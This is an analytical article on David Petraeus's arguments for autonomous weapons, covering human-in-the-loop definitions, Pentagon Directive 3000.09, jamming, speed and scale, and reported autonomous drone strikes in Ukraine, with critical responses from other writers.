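# David Petraeus on autonomous weapons and human control

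## What does it mean for a human to be in or on the loop, and who is Petraeus to judge?

David Petraeus is a retired four-star US Army general and former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In essays and interviews, he argues that armed drones, which people now mostly steer by radio, will eventually be controlled by their own software as they fly and fight. He calls such machines "algorithmically piloted". He expects commanders to govern them by setting missions and limits beforehand instead of approving each strike.

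His argument is part of a wider dispute over autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. States have not agreed on an exact definition, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the public debate therefore uses looser terms, describing a person as in, on or out of the "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

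### One strike, three roles

Imagine a drone with a camera, a warhead and image-recognition software, circling above a road behind enemy lines. Its crew have set the software to look for armoured vehicles. One drives into view and the software marks it as a match.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture back and keeps circling. An operator studies it, perhaps notices an ambulance close behind, and decides whether to approve the attack. If the operator is slow or the radio link fails, the target vehicle drives on.

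With a human on the loop, the operator receives the same picture, along with a warning that the drone is about to dive. The drone strikes unless the operator aborts.

When the human is out of the loop, no picture from the drone reaches anyone who could act on it. The crew learn the result only after the drone has struck, if at all.

The hardware and software can be the same whether a human is in the loop or on it. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does. Supervision from on the loop lasts only as long as the communications link. If the enemy jams, or drowns out, the radio or satellite signals a drone needs while it is in the air, the human is then out of the loop, and the drone can still attack unless its designers programmed it to break off. Even with a working link, an operator who has two seconds to judge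 a blurred image is nominally on the loop but has very little influence.

These distinctions don't measure a machine's technical sophistication. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about the American military's own categories, which depend mainly on the operator's part in choosing and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) discusses two weapons that show how a simpler machine can have less human supervision than a more capable one. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar transmitters. It is a narrow device by present standards, yet it arguably counts as fully autonomous. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according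 to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still made the final call on each engagement.

Inspecting the hardware therefore cannot show whether a human is in or on the loop, and an order or a software setting can change which one applies. Even afterwards, outsiders may struggle to establish which role a person played. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

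### From remote control to autonomy from launch

In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Petraeus and Isaac C. Flanagan instead place weapons on a spectrum from machines a person steers throughout to machines that carry out a mission by themselves.

Remote control is the familiar end of the spectrum, as when an operator in Nevada flies a Predator drone over Afghanistan through a continuous communications link. The US military had 90 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and nearly 11,000 in 2015, and by the essay's estimate the war in Ukraine now consumes some 200,000 remotely piloted drones a month. Even an attack with no soldiers at the front can be remotely controlled. In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground vehicles that laid and cleared mines and opened fire, while drones watched and bombed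 from above. The machines did not communicate with each other, so pilots in separate places followed shared video feeds and timed their moves by hand. Petraeus and Flanagan consider the assault impressive coordination but not autonomy.

For them, autonomy begins when the mission no longer needs the person at the controls. In the form already common in Ukraine, a pilot flies the drone until jamming cuts the link, and onboard software then carries on until the pilot regains control or the mission ends. Whether this takes the human out of the loop depends on how much the pilot had decided before the link broke. Just Security reports two cases that differ in how much people decided. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and detonate even after losing the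 signal. The V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved at any stage, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

Petraeus and Flanagan call the far end of the range autonomy from launch. These systems would act on their own from the start of a mission, coordinating with other machines in a formation, responding to changing conditions and choosing among actions that a commander has authorised. People would watch, and could redirect or abort the mission while communications stayed open. Petraeus and Flanagan say that this exists only in an early form, with thousands of drones that have AI-assisted targeting among millions that are remotely controlled.

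The two authors reject the comparison between autonomy from launch and cruise missiles, which have flown by themselves for decades. A cruise missile of the kind they have in mind follows a set path to a fixed location that somebody chose before launch. Under autonomy from launch, the commander sets permissions and limits, and the software determines the place, the moment and possibly the target during the flight. A reviewer can check the missile's chosen location against a map before anyone fires, but for the formation can check only the rules, and must then estimate how the software will apply them in circumstances nobody has listed.

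The authors do not describe their spectrum in terms of loops, but the terms apply fairly directly. With autonomy from launch, a human is on the loop while the link holds and out of the loop once it fails. Since the authors expect links to fail often, a reader may infer that they accept having a human out of the loop as a normal part of operations.

### What Pentagon policy asks for

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on these weapons. Its categories only roughly match terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop."

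| Person's role | Category in the directive | If the operator stays silent | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | No attack | No |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages by itself, but an operator can step in | The attack goes ahead | Yes, except for certain defences against incoming weapons and other equipment |
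| Out of the loop | Autonomous: selects and engages with no further intervention | The attack goes ahead | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous by its definition. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, once a human has selected the group. That is looser than requiring a human to approve each attack, which is what most people understand by a human in the loop.

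The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a note of 13 March that this judgment lies in assessing the surroundings and deciding to send the weapon out, after which the weapon may act by itself. A person therefore doesn't have to approve every strike, though many people think the directive requires it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. It was writing about the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 version doesn't use the phrase either, and it doesn't define "appropriate". American officials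 have described the word as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

The directive is stricter about procedure. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

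Petraeus and Flanagan imagine a commander who authorises machines to strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor. Under the directive, a general class of target does not count as a specific target group, so on a plain reading a formation of machines following that order would be an autonomous weapon system. The directive does not forbid such a formation, but it would need both rounds of senior approval. Cases near the boundary are harder. Just Security describes a swarm that a brigade sends against one particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The current wording does not resolve whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one under the original order.

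That wording may not last. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June 2026 President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. This puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules. An earlier order hints at how they may change. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the department in January 2026 to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied a reassessment of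 earlier restraints.

The organisation of the force is also changing. In March Petraeus and Flanagan complained that the United States had created no new unmanned systems force. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had received deadlines for setting up the command.

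### Petraeus's experience and interests

Petraeus served for more than 37 years and held six consecutive commands as a general, five of them in combat, according to Aspen Security Forum's *David Petraeus*. He led the multinational force in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, during the troop increase known as the surge, and later US Central Command. He commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and ran the CIA in 2011 and 2012, according to Walker & Dunlop's *David Petraeus*.

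This record gives weight to what he says about command. He presents autonomy from launch as a problem of delegation, in which a commander must turn an intention into instructions that others can carry out when they are out of contact, and few people have done that on his scale. His record is much less help in judging how reliably software tells a tank from a tractor when the camera shakes and the enemy is trying to fool it. His last military command ended more than a decade before the drone war he now describes, and he knows that war as a visitor. On one trip he spoke to MacAlpine for *"Software-Defined Warfare" Has Arrived* on the sidelines of the Yalta European Strategy forum in Kyiv. Visitors of his rank get excellent access to commanders and manufacturers, but they depend a good deal on what their hosts choose to show them, so his claims about how the machines perform need support from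 field evidence.

Petraeus also has financial interests in fields related to autonomous weapons. He joined the investment firm KKR in 2013 and is a partner there. He also chairs the KKR Global Institute and KKR Middle East. The Paley Center for Media's announcement of a May 2026 talk, *A Conversation with General David H. Petraeus* (2026), lists him as a KKR partner and chairman of the Global Institute. He sits on the boards of Optiv, a cybersecurity firm, and OneStream, a software maker, and advises Advanced Navigation, which makes navigation equipment. An older biography, NACD's *General David H. Petraeus*, says he chaired Advanced Navigation's international advisory board. Both that biography and his Aspen Security Forum profile call him a "personal venture investor" without naming the investments.

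The link to Advanced Navigation is the most relevant of these. Jamming creates demand for vehicles that can navigate without outside signals, so a company in that business stands to gain if armies come to share his forecast. The biographies neither establish nor rule out that he owns shares in drone manufacturers. A reader may fairly infer that he has a commercial interest in higher spending on military technology, and may discount his calls for mass production somewhat for that reason, but it would be going too far to infer that the interest produced the opinion. Some of his arguments are awkward for hardware sellers. Small Wars Journal, in *Petraeus* (2026), summarised an article in which he and Flanagan warned that the Pentagon's $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare could be wasted without matching doctrine.

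Petraeus has addressed autonomy, or the drone warfare out of which it is growing, on these occasions among others:

- March 2026: the *Foreign Affairs* essay with Flanagan.
- Week of 10 April 2026: an interview with World at Stake, which Ma (2026), in *Ukraine will have the most important defense industrial base*, reported in *Fortune*.
- April 2026: an interview with CBS News, the basis of CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept ..." from Ukraine*.
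- May 2026: the article with Flanagan in *The Hill*.
- Undated: the interview with MacAlpine in Kyiv for UNITED24 Media.
- Undated: a conversation for the Economic Club of New York, released as The Forum with Becky Quick's *Inside the Future of Warfare with General David H. Petraeus*.

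## Why does he think jamming and speed will force autonomy?

Petraeus expects autonomy because jamming will cut pilots off from their drones, people will react too slowly, and armies will have too few pilots for all the drones they can build. He often treats these reasons as one argument, but they justify different amounts of autonomy. Software can fly a drone to an area and steer it into a target while a person still picks the target. Letting software pick the target too is a much bigger step and needs a stronger argument.

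### Jamming

In April 2026 Petraeus described to CBS News a zone of roughly 20 miles around the front line, full of remotely piloted drones whose links both armies jam. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and carries the pilot's signals, so radio jammers can't block them. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and cable is in short supply. Petraeus expects "algorithmically piloted drones that you can't jam" to be a more lasting remedy.

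CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes how software copes when jamming cuts off both the pilot and satellite navigation. A complete attack without either signal involves five jobs:

1. **Staying in the air.** VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction, so the drone crosses the jammed area instead of crashing in it.
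2. **Working out its position.** The software estimates how far the drone has moved from the way the ground shifts between camera frames. Long-range drones also compare the camera's view with stored satellite images, and may follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.
3. **Recognising objects.** An image-recognition model scans the scene, labels what it finds as a vehicle, a person or a building, and tracks it.
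4. **Choosing a target.** In normal Ukrainian practice, the pilot does this by looking at the video and locking the system onto one object.
5. **Making the final approach.** In one Ukrainian product, which costs $50 to $100 per drone, one algorithm follows the target while another handles the flying.

Jamming forces the choice of target to be automated only if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, and often the pilot sees one first. The portable jammers that protect valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, while CSIS says recognition software can lock on from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat. A pilot can therefore choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area. At 100 km/h, for example, a drone locked on from 1 kilometre away would hit the target 36 seconds later. An ambulance could pull up in that time, but a person would still have chosen the target.

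This limited autonomy seems to bring most of the military benefit. People CSIS interviewed said that strikes succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, and those figures are for drones that mostly attack targets a person has picked. Some of the interviewees make the equipment, however, and the gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand.

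Petraeus has a stronger case where jamming covers most of the route. Large, generator-powered jammers can disrupt signals over much wider areas, and Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting to lose contact within minutes. A commander could send the drone to fixed coordinates, control it through a cable or order it to turn back when the link fails. But none of these would let a drone hunt a moving vehicle deep in jammed territory, so a commander who insists on doing that has to let software choose the target.

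Some links survive jamming, so it is less clear how often commanders face that choice. Petraeus and Flanagan say Ukraine lost no machines to jamming in the remotely controlled assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, which they credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. CSIS describes an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone that flew 95 kilometres into contested territory in 2024 and sent back the coordinates of a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on a human operator for its final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operators stayed in contact.

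A drone without a radio link can still be stopped. Inflatable tanks and camouflage can fool its recognition software, and fog, snow and darkness can blind an ordinary camera.

### Speed

Petraeus was already citing speed as a reason for autonomy in 2023, when the journalist Peter Bergen asked him at what point humans would drop out of the loop. Audible's *"In the Room with Peter Bergen" transcript* records his answer that this will happen when "it is machine on machine and the slowest machine loses". By that reasoning, a machine that waits for a person at the final moment will lose to one that doesn't. Petraeus had just described a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, with hypersonic weapons and sophisticated swarms, and had called the drones then used in Ukraine "pretty modest in their capabilities". In the March 2026 essay, he and Flanagan went further, writing that "the side that waits for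 human approval before acting will lose".

The 2023 version is easier to defend. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS of a plan for sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench, take off when an enemy drone approached, and ram it or explode beside it. The target would have nobody aboard, and the soldiers in the trench might have only seconds, so waiting for a person to approve the attack could let the enemy drone reach them.

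Attacks on people often leave an operator more time to decide. Petraeus told CBS News that he had watched surveillance drones take turns tracking a Russian soldier at the front before attack drones went in. An operator could have approved that strike without losing the target. Much of the delay that he and Flanagan want to eliminate comes earlier, while staff brief a commander, the commander deliberates, and subordinates pass orders to pilots. Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map of positions and targets, can shorten that process without removing the operator who approves the attack.

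Speed also matters when a target is moving, because video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h covers 44 to 67 metres in that time. Onboard software solves this by steering the final approach, which it can do after the pilot has chosen the vehicle.

In Jackson School Journal's *A Conversation with General David H. Petraeus on Strategic Military Leadership* (2024), Petraeus says that future warfare will be so fast that keeping humans in the loop will be a major disadvantage in many operations. He compares this to air and missile defence, which already faces the problem because it must often "hit a bullet with a bullet". There, the machine carries out the engagement "once the human clears it to do so".

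It isn't clear whether the human in his missile defence example approves each interception or switches on an automatic mode and lets it run. The first reading undercuts his conclusion, because it shows that a human can stay in the loop even at extreme speed, while the second supports it. Ukrainian World Congress' *General Petraeus* (2024) quotes him as saying in the same month that the human's role is "to allow the machine to act on the algorithms that it has", which is closer to the second reading.

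Even on that reading, the analogy fits ground attack poorly. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, has nobody aboard and may kill people if the defenders hesitate. A drone over a village must distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or detect that the soldier is wounded or surrendering. If its operator hesitates, the result is usually a missed target, though hesitation can get friendly troops killed when a gun is about to fire on them.

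Missile defence has also failed, even though its setting is narrow. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew authorised the shot, but they were relying on that classification and had little time to question it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Both shootdowns show the danger of trusting automatic classification, and the Tornado case also shows how little protection a hurried human approval may add.

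### Scale

On 1 September 2026, Petraeus told the House of Lords that fully autonomous systems would remove "the constraint imposed by the number of human pilots" and permit much larger operations, including swarms against which there is currently "no adequate defense", according to UK Defence Journal. A few days later, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026) quoted him as saying that pilots now have to sit with a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes at a time.

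Suppose an army wants 100 drones in the air at once. With one pilot for each drone, it needs 100 pilots, each busy for 30 to 60 minutes. If software does the flying and one person supervises 20 drones, it needs five people. The ratio of 20 drones per person is an assumption, and Petraeus did not give one.

Those five people could still approve strikes. Each would have an average of 90 seconds per drone during a 30-minute flight, or three minutes during an hour-long one. That may be enough if the drones find targets one at a time. If ten of a supervisor's drones find targets within the same ten seconds, the supervisor can't examine them all, so either some drones wait or the software attacks without approval. Scale therefore makes human approval difficult mainly when many drones arrive together.

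Pilots' flying time limits how many drones an army can fly at once more than how many it can launch in a day. The March essay's estimate of 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month works out at about 6,700 a day. If each flight lasts 30 to 60 minutes, roughly 420 to 840 pilots working eight-hour shifts could cover the flying time. An army would need far more people in practice, because crews also travel, hide, prepare drones and suffer casualties. Autonomous features also ease the shortage of pilots by making drones simpler to control. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use these features in anything from 30 minutes to a day, whereas piloting by hand had taken extensive practice.

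CSIS defines a swarm as drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together, so many drones supervised by one person aren't necessarily a swarm. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with such swarms in 2025. A Ukrainian defence source told Hauschild in September 2026 that large AI-enabled swarms were still not achievable.

Jamming may be part of the difficulty, because drones that coordinate by radio also give the enemy the links between them to attack. A drone that sends and receives nothing has no link to jam, but it can't tell its neighbours what it has found. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations to keep coordinating after losing contact with their commander, but they don't explain how the links between the drones would survive.

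### Reported autonomous killings and his forecasts

Petraeus told the Lords that remotely piloted systems inflict the "overwhelming majority" of Russian casualties in Ukraine. RUSI's *The Future of War*, a podcast summary from the British defence institute where he is senior vice-president, attributes nearly 90 per cent of Russia's front-line killed and wounded to unmanned systems. These figures show how effective drones can be with humans still at the controls.

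CSIS concluded in 2025 that AI had taken over only some functions and that people still decided when to attack. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

A report that became public on 10 June 2026 suggests there had already been an exception. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Once in "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. A secret test of ten drones would not greatly change CSIS's picture of ordinary practice.

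If the account is accurate, such attacks were possible in 2024, but it doesn't show that jamming had made them necessary, because the drones cut the link themselves after somebody had selected the mode. There is also no public record of how many soldiers they killed or whether they attacked anything by mistake, so the test can't show that software chose targets better or faster than a pilot would have.

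Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed loosening the rule with defence companies. One academic inferred that the 2024 test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. The discussions about loosening the ban suggest the opposite, but both inferences are weak without the test results.

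A Russian attack reported in August 2026 left more physical evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which isn't sold in Russia but is available through resellers. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found the Nvidia module in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. The code can reveal what the drone was built to recognise, but it can't by itself prove that no operator was in contact at the time. The hardware doesn't prove this either, since the German company Quantum Systems uses computers from the same Nvidia range in reconnaissance drones that it says keep humans in the loop. Hauschild cites military experts who said that people had programmed the destination of AI-equipped Russian drones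 found in Zaporizhzhia in August, but that the drones could choose their exact targets. He adds that such software can tell civilians from soldiers, but gives no error rate.

In April 2026 Petraeus told CBS News that fully autonomous systems, with humans defining the missions and machines executing them, would be possible "within a couple of years", perhaps first in Ukraine. If the Chasiv Yar account is true, individual drones had already reached that point almost two years before he spoke.

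His more recent forecasts are about the number of autonomous systems in use. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) reports that he expects increasing use of them in Ukraine by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Warns Militaries Cannot Wait Five Years to Adapt to Drone Warfare* (2026), relying on the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reports that later in October he told a conference in New Delhi that they would become more numerous in late 2026 or in 2027. Neither account gives a figure, so even a small increase would make his forecasts correct.

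He makes a bolder forecast for 2030, when he expects the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", in which software would gather data from many sensors and direct many weapons with little or no human involvement. By comparison, the Chasiv Yar report describes ten drones, and the August report describes one.

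## Which decisions would he give to algorithms, and which to people?

Petraeus would keep a person responsible for an attack but have that person decide earlier. In his 2023 interview with Peter Bergen in Audible's *What Keeps General David Petraeus Up at Night?*, he said the human in the loop would stop being the one who pulls the trigger and become "the human who designs the algorithm". The designer sets the conditions under which the machine may act by itself, once somebody has authorized it to. By the usual definition, the designer isn't in the loop, because nobody approves the individual attack.

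He has since used "on the loop" in a similarly unusual way. According to the rough transcript in Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), he told a panel on 18 July 2025 that the human in the loop would become the human on the loop, "in other words, establishing the criteria" for the machine's mission and tasks. The person he described could finish work before launch. Listeners may take the phrase to mean that a supervisor could abort the mission, but he did not promise that.

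On the same panel, he also described a smaller role for the designer. He said AI would write the algorithms "with a few bits of input from humans", and the human might not "even be on the loop all that much". How much of the design is the designer's own matters a good deal if the designer is supposed to replace the person at the trigger. These were passing remarks, and Petraeus and Flanagan do not repeat them in their March 2026 essay, which focuses on the commander who writes the orders.

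### The division of labour

Petraeus and Flanagan would give machines the sensing, targeting, movement, timing and striking. They would have people decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike helps or harms the political purpose of the war. They want these decisions to stay "irreducibly human", especially in democracies.

Most of the commander's work comes before launch. The commander sets the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the prohibited actions and the conditions for aborting. The orders must also cover what the machines do if they lose contact or meet something unexpected.

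The authors compare this to giving a task to a trusted subordinate, but concede that software needs much more explicit instructions. A captain ordered to destroy vehicles on a road will probably hold fire if the next one is towing a trailer full of children, even though nobody mentioned trailers. Software will do so only if its designers or commander provided for such a case.

In their article for *The Hill*, which Small Wars Journal summarised, they say that military training does not yet produce leaders who can turn a commander's intent into instructions a machine can execute. Less than 2 per cent of the proposed autonomous warfare budget, or under $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration, and they asked Congress to reserve at least 5 per cent, about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design. Another complaint, in the March essay, was that no major command had the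 job of writing doctrine for autonomous formations. According to Livingstone's *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (2026), Petraeus has since praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Armoured vehicles near a hospital

The order in the essay is to strike armoured vehicles moving in a corridor, but a human must confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The order's effect depends on whether the radio link is working.

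| Position of the vehicle | Link open | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, more than 500 metres from a hospital or school | The machine strikes, and a supervisor may have time to abort | The machine strikes, and nobody can abort |
| In the corridor, within 500 metres of one | The machine asks a person and waits for the answer | No answer can arrive, so the machine follows a rule set before launch |

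Petraeus and Flanagan do not say what the rule in the last case should be. The sensible reading is that the machine must hold fire in the area around the hospital whenever the link fails, because no other rule respects the requirement for human confirmation. If the machine could strike after waiting a minute for a reply, an enemy could reduce the hospital's protection to a one-minute delay by jamming the link.

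That sacrifices some of the tempo that, according to the same essay, wins wars. The delay is often short. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h straight past the hospital crosses the one-kilometre-wide circle in two minutes, and the drone can attack it on the far side. But a vehicle that parks beside the hospital is safe from the formation for as long as the jamming lasts, so an enemy who works out the rule has a reason to park there and keep jamming. Each circle also covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so twenty in a city that didn't overlap would cover nearly 16. An army that applied the order faithfully would get most of its extra speed in open country and rather little in towns. Petraeus and Flanagan evidently accept some waiting, so their warning that the side that waits "will lose" is too sweeping even for their own purposes.

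In the rest of the corridor, the danger is that the machines will carry on when they should stop. Suppose the formation takes off at noon, and at 12:20 the commander learns that friendly troops are driving captured enemy vehicles through the corridor. The commander can call off the attack if the link is working, but if the enemy has jammed it, the machines will keep hunting until they reach a time limit or meet some other condition for aborting. Petraeus wants autonomy mainly because of jamming, but he and Flanagan acknowledge that jamming also removes the supervisor's power to abort.

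A short time limit would reduce the risk. If the authorisation lapsed after 15 minutes, the machines would have stopped by 12:20. But a drone flying at 100 km/h can travel only 25 km in that time, so a commander who wants to strike deep behind the front has to accept a longer period without supervision.

Jamming can weaken the geographical limits too. If a drone loses satellite navigation and misjudges positions by 100 metres, it may treat a vehicle 400 metres from a school as though it were 500 metres away. The limits also cover only places that are on the map, and a clinic that opened in a basement last week may not be.

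A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 closely resembled the situation in which the link is cut. It appears to be the attack behind the August reports of an autonomous drone that killed three Ukrainians. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that a group of drones was completely beyond its operators' control. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them.

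Petraeus could fairly answer that the Russians had set bad limits. Moffett himself thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, and the corridor order is much narrower. But better limits would not have corrected the flight path. A supervisor with a working link might have aborted in time, although guided weapons with human operators also miss. It is unclear from the account how long the drone was off course.

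### Can a commander foresee enough?

Ordinary code can enforce some limits by comparing the time with a deadline, or an estimated position with a boundary, and engineers can test it thoroughly. An instruction to strike only armoured vehicles relies instead on an image-recognition model that has learned from examples what an armoured vehicle looks like. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts older automated weapons, in which engineers could trace why an input produced an output, with machine-learning systems, which are "trained, not programmed". Nobody can reliably predict how machine-learning systems will behave in conditions unlike their training.

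This makes the commander's instruction for unforeseen circumstances the weakest part of the order. The software can follow it only if it detects that the circumstances are unfamiliar. A recognition model can label an object with high confidence even when the object is unlike anything in its training data, and the drone then carries on.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, doubts that more data will solve the problem. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

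Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that in close ground combat a soldier has to infer intent. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In his view, software can compare the image with patterns but cannot judge which of these is true.

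Ramos's story supports this less well than he suggests. A trained officer with air support, radios and several sources of information made the wrong decision, and software might have made a better one. Testing could show whether machines make more mistakes than soldiers in such conditions, but Ramos gives no error rates. His distinction between environments is more persuasive. A tank in a corridor known to contain enemy armour is a fairly well-defined target, while whether a person in a doorway is a lawful target may depend on what he is doing. Petraeus and Flanagan used armoured vehicles as their example and did not show what an order for attacking people would look like.

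The best reply in their essay is that commanders can exercise judgment beforehand. Ramos decided under fire, about twenty hours into a battle, but a commander who writes limits before a mission can consult lawyers, intelligence officers and engineers, and can reserve doubtful cases for human confirmation. This is a good answer when doubtful cases can be recognised in advance, as a hospital usually can. It helps much less with the child by the road, because the commander would have to describe in advance what makes the scene doubtful.

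Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives Petraeus more support in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He proposes that control of a system is meaningful if a human can "understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise that control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and if they do less of one they must do more of another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road after years of teaching, but may need to take the other child's hand. DiNapoli also rejects the demand that somebody always be able to intervene, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that don't meet it.

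The human who designs the algorithm can therefore count as exercising real control. But DiNapoli's trade-off creates a problem for Petraeus, because once jamming has cut off the operator and the supervisor, human control depends entirely on design and testing. DiNapoli describes the trials of a new army rifle and its ammunition, which took 1.5 million rounds and more than 20,000 hours of testing by soldiers. Petraeus and Flanagan treat Ukraine as a model because it updates its drone software every two weeks. Doing 20,000 hours of testing for each update would take 250 soldiers working full time for those two weeks. Simulation could replace much of that testing, and not every update changes the targeting software. Still, Petraeus and Flanagan don't explain in their essay how an army should test its software, and an army that speeds up its updates while giving up supervision needs a very good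 account of that.

DiNapoli's requirement that people understand the system also conflicts with Petraeus's 2025 remark about AI writing the algorithms. Extensive testing could partly make up for this, since DiNapoli accepts that people may learn how a system behaves without knowing its inner workings in detail. A few bits of human input alone would not be enough.

DiNapoli also imagines an autonomous Reaper drone that kills civilians without breaking any rule. The drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they turn into a quieter one, and fires. The strike is lawful but kills some civilians. One block further on, the fighters would have been in a clearing with no civilians. A commander could have ordered drones to wait whenever a safer moment was likely, but only by anticipating the problem. DiNapoli asks whether a human operator would have waited, which is uncertain.

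### Tactical strikes and escalation

Petraeus and Flanagan assign strikes to machines and escalation to people, but a strike can itself be an escalation. In a scenario they describe, one side's autonomous systems attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences respond in kind, and within minutes both are in an exchange "that no human commander intended or authorized". This could happen even with every machine working as instructed.

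How much this matters depends on the kind of conflict. In Ukraine, where two armies have been destroying each other's vehicles for years, the loss of one more tank is unlikely to change the course of the war. In the South China Sea, where Petraeus and Flanagan also expect autonomous systems to be useful, sinking a single patrol boat could start a war. Counterinsurgency is even harder for their scheme. They write that no algorithm can determine whether a strike will "create more enemies than it takes off the battlefield", and they want commanders to keep control of such decisions. That question arises with nearly every strike in a counterinsurgency, yet they also expect autonomous systems to shorten the time between finding and striking a target in those wars.

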